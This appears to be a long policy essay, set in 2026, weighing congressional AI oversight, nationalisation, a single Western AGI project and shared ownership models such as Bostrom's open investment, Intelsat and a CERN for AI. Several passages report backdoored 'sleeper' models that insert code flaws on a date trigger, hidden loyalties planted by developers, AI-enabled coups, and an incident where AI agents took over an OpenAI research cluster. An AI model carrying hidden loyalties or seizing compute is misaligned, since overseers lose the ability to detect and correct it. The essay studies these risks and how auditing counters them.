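Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gave them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. Wiblin later counted 56 in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. The new members take office in January 2027.

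Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority block a vote. On Wiblin's count, if all Democrats voted together, they would still need four Republicans. Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto any bill Congress passes. To override a veto, Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans.

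Wiblin thinks some measures might still be popular enough for Congress to pass them over a veto, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches", but thinks they might also have enough support. Of these, incident reports would help the public learn the most, since committee members can talk about what they read unless it's classified.

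Congress could also add AI provisions to bills that the president would find hard to veto. Wiblin would use one to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small federal office that tests frontier models. The annual defence bill sets policy and separate bills supply the money, so Wiblin isn't quite right to say that it keeps the government running. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. It is still the obvious place to require the Pentagon to publish the usage terms of its AI contracts or report accidents involving AI, because it passes almost every year and already covers military procurement.

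The Senate can question and reject nominees for AI-related jobs. According to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026), the new majority can delay Trump's appointments and investigate his administration.

Hearings are probably the most useful of these tools in the short run, because a committee can issue a subpoena (an order to testify or hand over documents) without the president's signature. Wiblin would ask which models the companies are training now, how much compute they use, and whether they have hidden any embarrassing safety tests. He also wants the full story of an incident in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster.

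Companies would find such a subpoena harder to resist than the Pentagon would. If a company refuses, the Senate can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The law that allows this doesn't cover federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department rarely prosecutes officials for defying Congress on the president's instructions. A committee's best threat against the Pentagon is to withhold money. So the new Congress may well learn more about commercial projects than about the military projects it funds.

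Wiblin doesn't think any of this is enough. He wants a law that slows AI development while models are around human level, and he expects a veto-proof majority for it would require another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. He therefore advises people to draft good legislation now. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few members had time to read it properly. Lawmakers writing an AI law in that mood could give officials sweeping powers over AI companies and forget to let anyone check how officials use those powers.

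## Would one government-led project be safer than several competing companies?

If Congress legislates in a hurry after a disaster, it might go beyond regulating AI companies and merge the leading ones into a single national project. Some people think it should do this even without a disaster. Some of them want to beat China to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), and others want to take AI away from its owners.

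### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects AI companies to join a venture with the government and the big cloud providers more or less voluntarily, and to deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does today. He also expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

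Aschenbrenner's first reason is espionage. He thinks no company could protect its model weights if China's intelligence service made stealing them its top priority. Guarding against this would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, rooms built for classified work and physical protection for the data centres. Anyone who stole the weights could ignore all the developer's precautions, so Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to justify the project.

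He also wants a tested chain of command. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and thinks chief executives should not control it any more than they should control nuclear missiles. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, whereas he says the special governance of AI companies collapsed the first time it was tested.

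Finally, a merged project could pool the West's chips and scientists. This should give it a longer lead over China, and it could use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months. Competing companies would first have to agree among themselves to wait.

The espionage argument is probably the best of these, but the original Manhattan Project counts against it. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 2017 somebody published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and North Korean hackers used one in the WannaCry attack. A government would probably guard model weights better than a start-up does, but a single project would also put everything worth stealing in one place.

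A government-led project would need the companies' computers, or far more money than the government has ever spent on such a project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, estimate that spending the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did would come to about $100 billion a year today. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest over seven times that in 2026.

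There was no public sign of The Project by December 2026, but the idea has some sympathy inside the industry. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman said during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he didn't think that was very likely to happen.

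### The argument from the left

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs shouldn't own. Much of his evidence comes from the industry. For example, Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic as a senior researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman says outsiders can't tell whether these companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

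Ackerman also attacks a bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself excuse a company from liability for smaller harms. But he is right that the company proposing the threshold has an interest in where it is set.

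Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over. The constitutional right to compensation and the limits of the Act would be obstacles to this.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026; Nathan Sanders, not the senator) argues that both companies began as public-spirited alternatives to Google and Meta but then came under the control of market incentives. The title makes nationalisation conditional on investors turning away, but Anthropic's investors backed it in November. If investors did turn away, a government could buy a developer cheaply but would also take on its computing bills. Fortune (2026) made a similar objection to the proposals for state stakes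 in June, calling a stake in companies that burn tens of billions a year "a bailout in a blazer".

Even socialists disagree about nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of AI under public ownership. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the technology is designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner wouldn't change this.

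The first objection is a real problem for Ackerman. He dislikes how AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but if the government took over the companies tomorrow, the president and the agencies he directs would run them. Ackerman would also need a plan for putting the public in charge.

### Innovation and liberty

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition among many firms shows which ideas work, and that if the government co-owned the companies, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

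Thierer also worries about free speech. The concern is more concrete for chatbots than for steel mills because many people now ask chatbots about politics, and a government that controlled the only frontier model could influence the answers.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) adds that dominance often fades without government help. In the 2010s, many serious people thought Facebook had become a permanent public square, but teenagers later left it. The comparison is less reassuring if AI can speed up its own development, because a leading company might use its AI to keep extending its lead.

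The innovation argument won't persuade people who think frontier AI is advancing too fast, since they would welcome a slower project. Governments have also done well on projects with one clear technical goal, such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, but they would probably do much worse at finding thousands of everyday uses for AI. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this and wants private companies to develop civilian uses once the initial danger has passed.

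Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a large national programme, but an open, civilian one like Apollo. They think secret military development would make the public suspicious of AI, as the association with bombs did for nuclear power. They also doubt that AGI is a "wonder weapon". If it is more like electricity, the country that uses it most widely will gain more than the one that builds it first, and there is much less reason to merge the companies.

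### Does a national race defeat itself?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on superintelligence giving the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument, along with a second assumption that states are rational and know what is at stake. The advantage must come in a leap too fast for rivals to match, and must be large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. They then argue that anyone who believes all this should be afraid to race:

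- **War.** China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. It would hold back if it didn't understand the danger, but that contradicts the second assumption. It would also hold back if it never found out, which is unlikely for something so big, or if it expected to win, in which case the United States might lose.
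- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. The sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage is, in theory, the kind of progress that is hardest to control.
- **Power concentration.** Whoever directed such an AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies.

A state has to get past all of these to win. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one after clearing those before it, it would succeed only about half the time.

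Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race.

To see the difference, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, racing alone 2, a race between both 1, and holding back while the other races 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 3p from restraint, and 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 from racing. Restraint is better if p is above one half, and a reliable way of verifying the rival's promises could raise it that far. But if racing alone were worth 4, racing would be worth 3p + 1 and would always win, as in a prisoner's dilemma. (These values are made up.)

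The choice therefore depends on whether a government would rather be the only one with superintelligence than have nobody build it. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons why it shouldn't. Their argument is weaker if the government expects a large but not decisive advantage, because it might then want the lead without expecting China to risk a war over it.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats the threat of attack as a possible source of stability. A state is in danger if its rival builds a superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it. Each state will therefore try to disable any rival project that threatens to leave it far behind, and if both know this, neither should start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction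 of the Cold War. They think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres. Such threats can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building and damage it. The paper cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against the programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea.

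None of those targets could have responded with a large nuclear strike. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test but decided against it, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with. So a missile attack on a superpower's data centres seems much less likely than a cyberattack.

Strong security creates a problem for both sides of the argument. *Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to racing, but points out that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only deterrent left, which would be dangerously unstable. Aschenbrenner wants The Project to be that hard to penetrate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also expects a race to raise the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, becomes a war.

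These arguments count more against a bid for dominance than against government ownership. China would have the same reason to sabotage a private company that was about to build superintelligence. But a national project would make the intention to dominate clearer, and an attacker would need to hit fewer targets.

### Forethought's comparison

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most careful comparison of one project with several. It looks at four main factors, though Forethought calls it a rough note.

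#### Racing between Western companies

A single project would reduce racing within the West because it would have no Western competitors. The reduction might be small, since teams inside the project could still compete and regulation might have slowed the separate companies anyway. Competition can also encourage safety, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer. If these benefits were large enough, merging the companies could make AI development less safe.

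Companies' behaviour in 2026 is mixed evidence on this question. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work, but Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause.

#### Racing with China

Forethought is unsure whether a single US project would intensify or ease the race with China. The United States can be more careful if it has a longer lead, and pooling all its chips in one project might lengthen that lead. But China could respond by merging its own projects.

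For example, suppose that American companies would reach some dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger cut the American time to 20 months and China did nothing, the lead would grow from six months to ten. If China also merged its projects and cut its time to 24 months, the lead would shrink to four.

Bureaucracy could slow the American project too, and China might try to slow it by blockading Taiwan. A government that had set up a project to beat China would also find it politically hard to justify pausing it, even with a comfortable lead. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, two hostile states can take as much risk as five less hostile companies.

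#### Theft of model weights

A single project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and more help from the government. But spies would try harder and might start earlier, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could also secure several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard.

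Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop terrorists and weaker states than to stop China, because China has both the skill and the motive to keep trying. This matters for Aschenbrenner's case, which is mostly about Chinese espionage.

#### Power concentration

Forethought is most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing or a commercial reason to sell advanced AI to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president could supervise one project in detail but not ten companies.

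Good design could reduce the danger of concentrating power in one project. For example, the project could train the models and test their safety, while many private companies adapted them and sold access. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But a powerful project might ignore such rules or get them changed, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive. If one company was going to pull far ahead anyway, merging the companies into one project would add less to the concentration of power.

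### "Probably net bad"

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but Forethought is very uncertain about this. It thinks how well either system is run matters more than the number of projects.

Aschenbrenner's essay contains the best reply to Forethought, although it came out six months earlier. Forethought assumes that regulators could control the worst effects of competition. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be far too slow if AI began to improve itself and the situation changed every week. Somebody would have to decide, on poor evidence, whether to delay a training run while China caught up. He thinks only a government project could take such decisions seriously enough, though he isn't confident that it would be competent.

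The events of 2026 only partly support this. Congress didn't pass a general law on frontier AI, which suggests regulation is slow. But the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models switched off within days of their launch, so a government can act quickly without owning the company.

The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. As an invented example, suppose a merger cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but raised the chance of a human dictatorship from 2% to 6%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk started at 10%, the merger would reduce it by two percentage points while adding four points of dictatorship risk. If the takeover risk started at 40%, the merger would reduce it by eight points, which would make the merger worth doing. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10% and says many others put it higher. Someone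 with a much higher estimate could accept most of Forethought's analysis and still want one project.

Aschenbrenner also says the project is inevitable, so the government should start early and do it well. Forethought agrees that an early start would be better if a merger is coming, but doubts that one is. Expensive training runs will reduce the number of developers, but if AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two. The government can also get heavily involved through contracts without merging the companies.

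### Could somebody use AI to seize power?

A permanent dictatorship is the worst outcome of concentrated power. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed help from many soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize power without that help. Most of what they describe would require AI much more capable than today's.

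#### Replacing people who might refuse

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The commander of the army's special forces later said he had received an order to drag the lawmakers out but did not follow it. The lawmakers voted down martial law within hours, but robots that always obeyed might have stopped them from voting.

A head of government could exploit this much more easily than a company head, because he already commands the army and the police and could replace their staff with AI. A chief executive could replace only his own employees, though that would still remove a check on him, since employees can leak, strike or resign.

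Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and rules that stop any one person from directing enough military AI to stage one. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a plotter can't corrupt all of it at once. A country with a single project would lose much of that last protection.

It is hard to ensure that a model would refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon has asked for models that rarely refuse, and a president who attempts a coup may claim that it is legal, as Yoon did. A model can't easily reject the government lawyers' interpretation of the law. A list of specific acts it must never assist, such as arresting legislators to stop a vote, might work better.

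#### Hidden loyalties

A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but secretly serve one person. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour.

A company head is better placed than a president to give AI models a secret loyalty, because his staff train the models that governments later install. At present he would need several engineers to help and keep quiet, but he would need fewer as AI took over more of the work. A president who only buys AI would find it hard to add a secret loyalty. He could do it more easily through a national project whose director he had chosen, although the director might make the models loyal to himself instead.

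The main safeguard is an audit by people who can inspect the model and how it was trained. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The project also needs security that prevents anyone, including its own leaders, from secretly changing the training.

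Competing developers would be useful auditors because few other people have the necessary skills. A national project could set up two separate teams to check each other, but both would have the same boss.

#### Exclusive access

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everybody else and using it to hack, persuade, plan or design weapons. Company heads currently get access to the best AI first. Anthropic had good safety reasons for holding back Mythos, and there is no evidence that anyone there used the model to gain power. But holding back a far stronger model could be dangerous, because only a few people would be able to use it.

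A head of government could do more with exclusive access to a frontier model than a company head could, because he could combine it with an army, police and secret intelligence. A company head would first have to turn that access into money, influence or control of somebody else's weapons, which would give others more time to notice. Under a single national project, the president might get access before anyone outside the project knew the model existed.

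The remedy is to share new capabilities with several independent groups, which could include Congress, the courts and outside researchers. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would limit the developer's lead, but each extra copy of the weights would give thieves another chance to steal them, so guarding against coups may make espionage easier.

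#### Who is the bigger danger?

Company heads are better placed to plant hidden loyalties in AI systems, and heads of government to replace people who might refuse orders. A government-led project would bring both opportunities under one command. It could also undermine Aschenbrenner's best defence of the chain of command, which is that officers can refuse illegal orders, because that safeguard works only while the armed forces still need officers to carry orders out.

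Having several competing companies isn't safe either, because one might pull far ahead or make a deal with a president. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any single project against coups from the start. A coup could also make an AI takeover easier, because a plotter whom most people oppose would have few people he could trust to oversee his AI.

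### The facts in dispute

People also weigh dictatorship, war and loss of control differently, but much of the argument is about facts.

| Question | Favours one project | Favours several |
|---|---|---|
| Would superintelligence give its first owner a decisive military advantage? | Yes, and rivals could not stop it in time | No, or rivals would attack before it was finished |
| How would China respond to a merger? | It would carry on as before | It would merge its own projects and try harder to steal or sabotage |
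| Can companies protect their weights with government help? | No | Yes |
| Can regulation restrain competing companies quickly enough? | No | Yes |
| How likely is AI to escape human control? | Likely, and a merger would greatly reduce the risk | Unlikely, or a merger would make little difference |
| Can Congress and the courts restrain a project that controls the best AI? | Yes, even after AI has replaced many officials and soldiers | No, not without rival developers |

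Some of these questions can be tested now. For example, the government could pay skilled hackers to try to steal model weights from several companies and from one of its own classified sites, then compare the results. Other questions can't be tested safely, such as whether a president would obey a court once he no longer needed people to carry out his orders.

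## What forms of shared or public ownership have been proposed?

A single national project would give one government sole control of frontier AI. Four other designs would share ownership or control more widely: companies that sell shares to the whole world, a consortium of allied governments, an international laboratory, and a public developer that works alongside private ones. American companies already come fairly close to the first design, but nobody has tried the other three at the frontier.

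### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI to companies and encouraging people everywhere to buy shares in them. The proposal allows for one leading company or several.

In Bostrom's proposal, shareholders would own the company, fund its work and vote on how it is run. Voting rights would be separate from rights to profits. In his example, every share earns profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Class B and C shares might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders. Even rival states could invest, perhaps up to 20% each.

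The host government, probably the United States, could stop the company from selling an unsafe product or training a more advanced model. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. The company's board could also refuse to do something the government wanted, so each side would have a partial veto.

Bostrom mainly argues that property rights are older and sturdier than any arrangement people could design for AGI in a hurry. Foreign governments with shares would have less reason to sabotage the company, and rich Americans with shares would oppose seizing it. He contrasts property rights with the wartime agreements in which Roosevelt promised Churchill that Britain and the United States would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, a cooperation Congress cut off in 1946. American courts will also follow a new statute if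 it conflicts with an older treaty, whereas the Constitution requires compensation for seized property, even if the owner is foreign.

But compensation may not satisfy shareholders, because a government that seized the first AGI could pay them in full and still keep what they had most wanted to share. Bostrom therefore also suggests physical safeguards, such as putting data centres abroad. Another is a switch that lets several countries act together to halt the company's data centres. With nine countries, for example, the machines might run only while at least four keep sending a coded signal, so six would have to stop sending it to halt them. Such a switch would make seizure less attractive, but keeping copies of the model weights in several countries would make them harder to guard.

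Events in 2026 moved both towards and away from this model. Anthropic and SpaceX listed their shares, which allows many more people to own part of a frontier project. But the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June, and Trump talked about taking stakes in AI companies. Bostrom admits that rivals may keep their own AGI projects if they expect the US government to withhold the product from them, however many shares they own.

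### Is world share ownership more equal than a national project?

Bostrom supports his proposal with a calculation about inequality. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. He bases this on a figure of 0.89 for all wealth and the fact that shares are more concentrated than other wealth.

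He compares this with a national project that all Americans own equally. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, and the other 95.8% would own nothing. If we rank everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest and plot their cumulative share of the project, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, or 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice this area, which is 0.958, or about 0.96.

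The national project is slightly more unequal than open investment by Gini score, but less unequal by the share the top 1% own. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its shares. In the national project, Americans, who are about 4.2% of humanity, would hold equal stakes, so the top 1% would own 1/4.2, or 24%. Open investment gets the better Gini score because many moderately wealthy people own something, even though the people at the top own more.

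The difference also nearly disappears if we count votes instead of profits. At Anthropic, the seven founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the other 49.9% were spread as unequally as shares in general (a Gini coefficient of 0.91), the Gini coefficient for votes would be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.955. This understates the concentration of control, because a holder with 50.1% decides every ordinary vote.

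Bostrom's own share classes could produce a similar result. If founders owned 1% of the shares as Class C and everyone else owned Class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But founders who can raise money without giving up control have little reason to agree to that.

#### Is a share like a citizen's vote?

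Each citizen gets one vote, which they can't sell and keep even if they are poor, whereas shareholders can buy as many votes as they can afford. A citizen's vote also covers much more than a company's business, because elections decide who controls the police, the courts and the army. But a shareholder's vote is specifically about the company, while an election combines the company with every other issue.

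Under open global investment, Americans, who make up 4.2% of humanity, would also keep their votes for the government that can stop the company if its model is dangerous. A shareholder in Kenya would gain some profits and perhaps a few corporate votes, but no vote for that government. Bostrom's calculation is therefore a reasonable comparison of who would get the money, but a poor guide to who would have influence.

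#### Do votes reach small shareholders?

Many people own shares through an index fund, whose manager usually votes on their behalf. Bostrom cites a 2017 study which found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together controlled about 25% of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. He compares fund managers to elected politicians, who also decide on behalf of many people. But savers usually choose a fund for its low fees, and they can't vote its manager out. Some managers now let clients choose between a few voting policies, which gives them a little more say.

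Small investors in private companies may have even less say. One reader of Bostrom's paper was invited to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, but declined. The reader recalls that small investors would have joined through a pooled fund whose manager held the votes.

The same reader objected that the proposal would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who the reader thinks have made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the rate stayed well below confiscatory levels. Such a tax would do more for people without shares than the right to buy some, though most of the revenue would go to the country where the company is based.

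### Intelsat: a consortium of governments

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat, a communications satellite network shared between countries, as a model for AI in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the 1960s the United States had a big lead in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. It invited its allies to share one instead, partly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and partly to keep the telephone company AT&T from getting a monopoly.

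Intelsat's members owned it together. They contributed capital and paid to use the satellites, and they received a return on their investment, satellite service and free access to the inventions. COMSAT, a private company that Congress set up, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the network. The United States started in 1964 with 60.1%, and the agreement guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote, which required support from at least some Europeans. For several of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but could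 not block them if those three voted with the United States.

This arrangement was temporary. The United States had control early on, while members were choosing the type of satellite, and in return it promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, greatly reduced US influence.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | "Intelsat for AGI", 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
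| American votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the network | 52% |
| Important decisions | The United States plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some after a delay | Several bodies, one of them with a single vote for each country | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members |
| Who runs it | COMSAT | Intelsat's own managers, after a transition that ended in 1979 | An international body that hires AI companies |
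| Rival projects | No regional systems | Allowed, after a set procedure | No frontier training outside the project |

Intelsat also developed quickly for an international organisation. Congress passed the law in August 1962, its members signed an agreement two years later, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The United States saved time by negotiating with a small group of allies and leaving the hardest questions for later. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition from cables and other satellites grew and the Cold War ended.

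#### How would it work for AGI?

The last column of the table comes from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that MacAskill describes as unfinished and probably wrong in its details. The United States would found the project with eight allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, which supply essential equipment for making chips. Members would invest in it and stop training frontier models anywhere else. Other countries that also stopped would get some shares and cheap access to the models, while countries that refused would be shut out of trade in AI.

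The United States could make most decisions alone. It would need more support to release model weights or to decide what values to train into the models. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds they need. (Companies could buy shares too, but without votes, which would push the founders' percentages up somewhat.)

Half of the computing would be in the United States, and every founder could switch off the data centres. The weights would be encrypted and split between the founders, so that at least six would be needed to unlock them. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over once AGI exists, but any one founder could stop work, even for a selfish reason, or threaten to do so whenever it lost a vote.

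The weighted votes, the small founding group and the temporary agreement could all carry over from satellites to AI, though the temporary agreement would be the riskiest to copy.

The United States had a reason to bargain over satellites because everyone expected its lead to shrink. A country that controlled the first AGI might instead see its lead grow, and could then ignore its promise to renegotiate.

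AGI would also matter far more to armed forces than Intelsat did. Intelsat was mainly commercial, and armed forces set up their own satellites for classified messages. The secret uses of a general-purpose model would be harder to separate from the civilian ones. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a project with many members could hardly keep the technology from spreading, and that this might be enough to rule out such a project. Forethought's answer is to give full access only to a few close allies.

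Allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. The United States could build satellites without them, but it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its best chips. That makes a deal with them more useful to Washington, though probably slower to negotiate.

### What do people mean by a "CERN for AI"?

A "CERN for AI" can mean a research centre, a new developer that tries to catch up with the leaders, or the only frontier project in the world. CERN itself is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states own it, pay roughly in proportion to their national incomes and have one vote each. According to Chatham House, it has concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards, and pooling money let its members build larger machines than they could have alone.

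#### Shared research

The European Commission's scientific advisers have proposed a distributed institute that would give scientists computing power, data and training to help them use AI in fields such as biology, according to Science|Business. Other people want a similar centre for research on AI safety. Governments would fund the work and scientists would do it, without any company having to close.

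Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, go further and propose a European institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose models as well as study them. European countries would own it with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each member would send a political representative to the board, with votes partly weighted by investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would have to approve major steps in scaling up or releasing models, and an executive director would run everything else. Companies could advise the institution and help fund it, but not vote.

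The institution proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is less than €12 billion a year, whereas Anthropic alone owes $69.8 billion on purchases and leases within twelve months. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the richest developer won't necessarily win, because the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively little money. Their institution might well make discoveries about reliability that others could use, but it would be unlikely to lead in capabilities on that budget.

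The proposed body would be a "joint undertaking", a legal form for European partnerships between governments and companies. An earlier joint undertaking, which buys supercomputers, started work ten months after it was proposed, but it had trouble hiring and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. Europe could probably create the new body much faster than it could hire people who know how to train frontier models.

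#### A sole frontier project

The most ambitious proposal would merge the world's frontier projects into one. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, likes the general idea of a CERN for AI but isn't sure it is the right plan. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares today's developers to people who must each put up a building alone because the law or distrust of other countries keeps them from working together.

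Opening a laboratory wouldn't make its rivals close, so governments would also have to ban frontier training everywhere else and check that nobody was cheating. Bostrom doubts they are willing to do this. He also points out that secrets would be very hard to keep in a laboratory with staff from all over the world, which doesn't matter much in particle physics but could matter a great deal with AGI.

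*A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026) argues that no realistic version of a CERN for AI would be very useful. Merging the AI companies and pausing development would make AI safer, but the companies' leaders would never agree to it. A new European developer would stay two or three generations behind, and a research centre couldn't make anyone follow its advice. The post recommends a treaty that forbids the most dangerous kinds of AI, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both measures would leave ownership as it is.

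The argument is convincing if the main problem is that nobody enforces safety rules. It is weaker if developers don't yet know how to make very capable models safe, because inspectors would then have no method to require.

### Public AI

A government can also build its own models without taking over anyone else's. In 2024 Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, argued for this on national security grounds. They want the federal government to have its own computers, models and technical staff, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. A government that depends on a few suppliers may pay too much, and may lose the expertise to judge what it is buying.

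Taxpayers would own and pay for a public AI developer, and elected politicians would control it through the officials they appoint. Such a developer might have made the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon less bitter, because a government with a good model of its own has less need to fight over a supplier's terms. But a government that relied on its own model would have no outside supplier to refuse a dangerous request.

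#### Could a government keep up?

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers for a national laboratory and for Microsoft, published a critique of the Vanderbilt proposal in 2024. He objects mostly on practical grounds, arguing that the government buys computers slowly, can't match what companies pay AI engineers, and would need to spend enormous sums to keep up.

The record of public supercomputers supports him. The Energy Department ordered Frontier, which has about 38,000 graphics chips, in May 2019 and opened it fully to users in April 2023. In 2024 xAI said it had installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. Cost is another obstacle. Matching what Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would cost about $12 billion a year, more than the National Science Foundation's entire 2024 budget.

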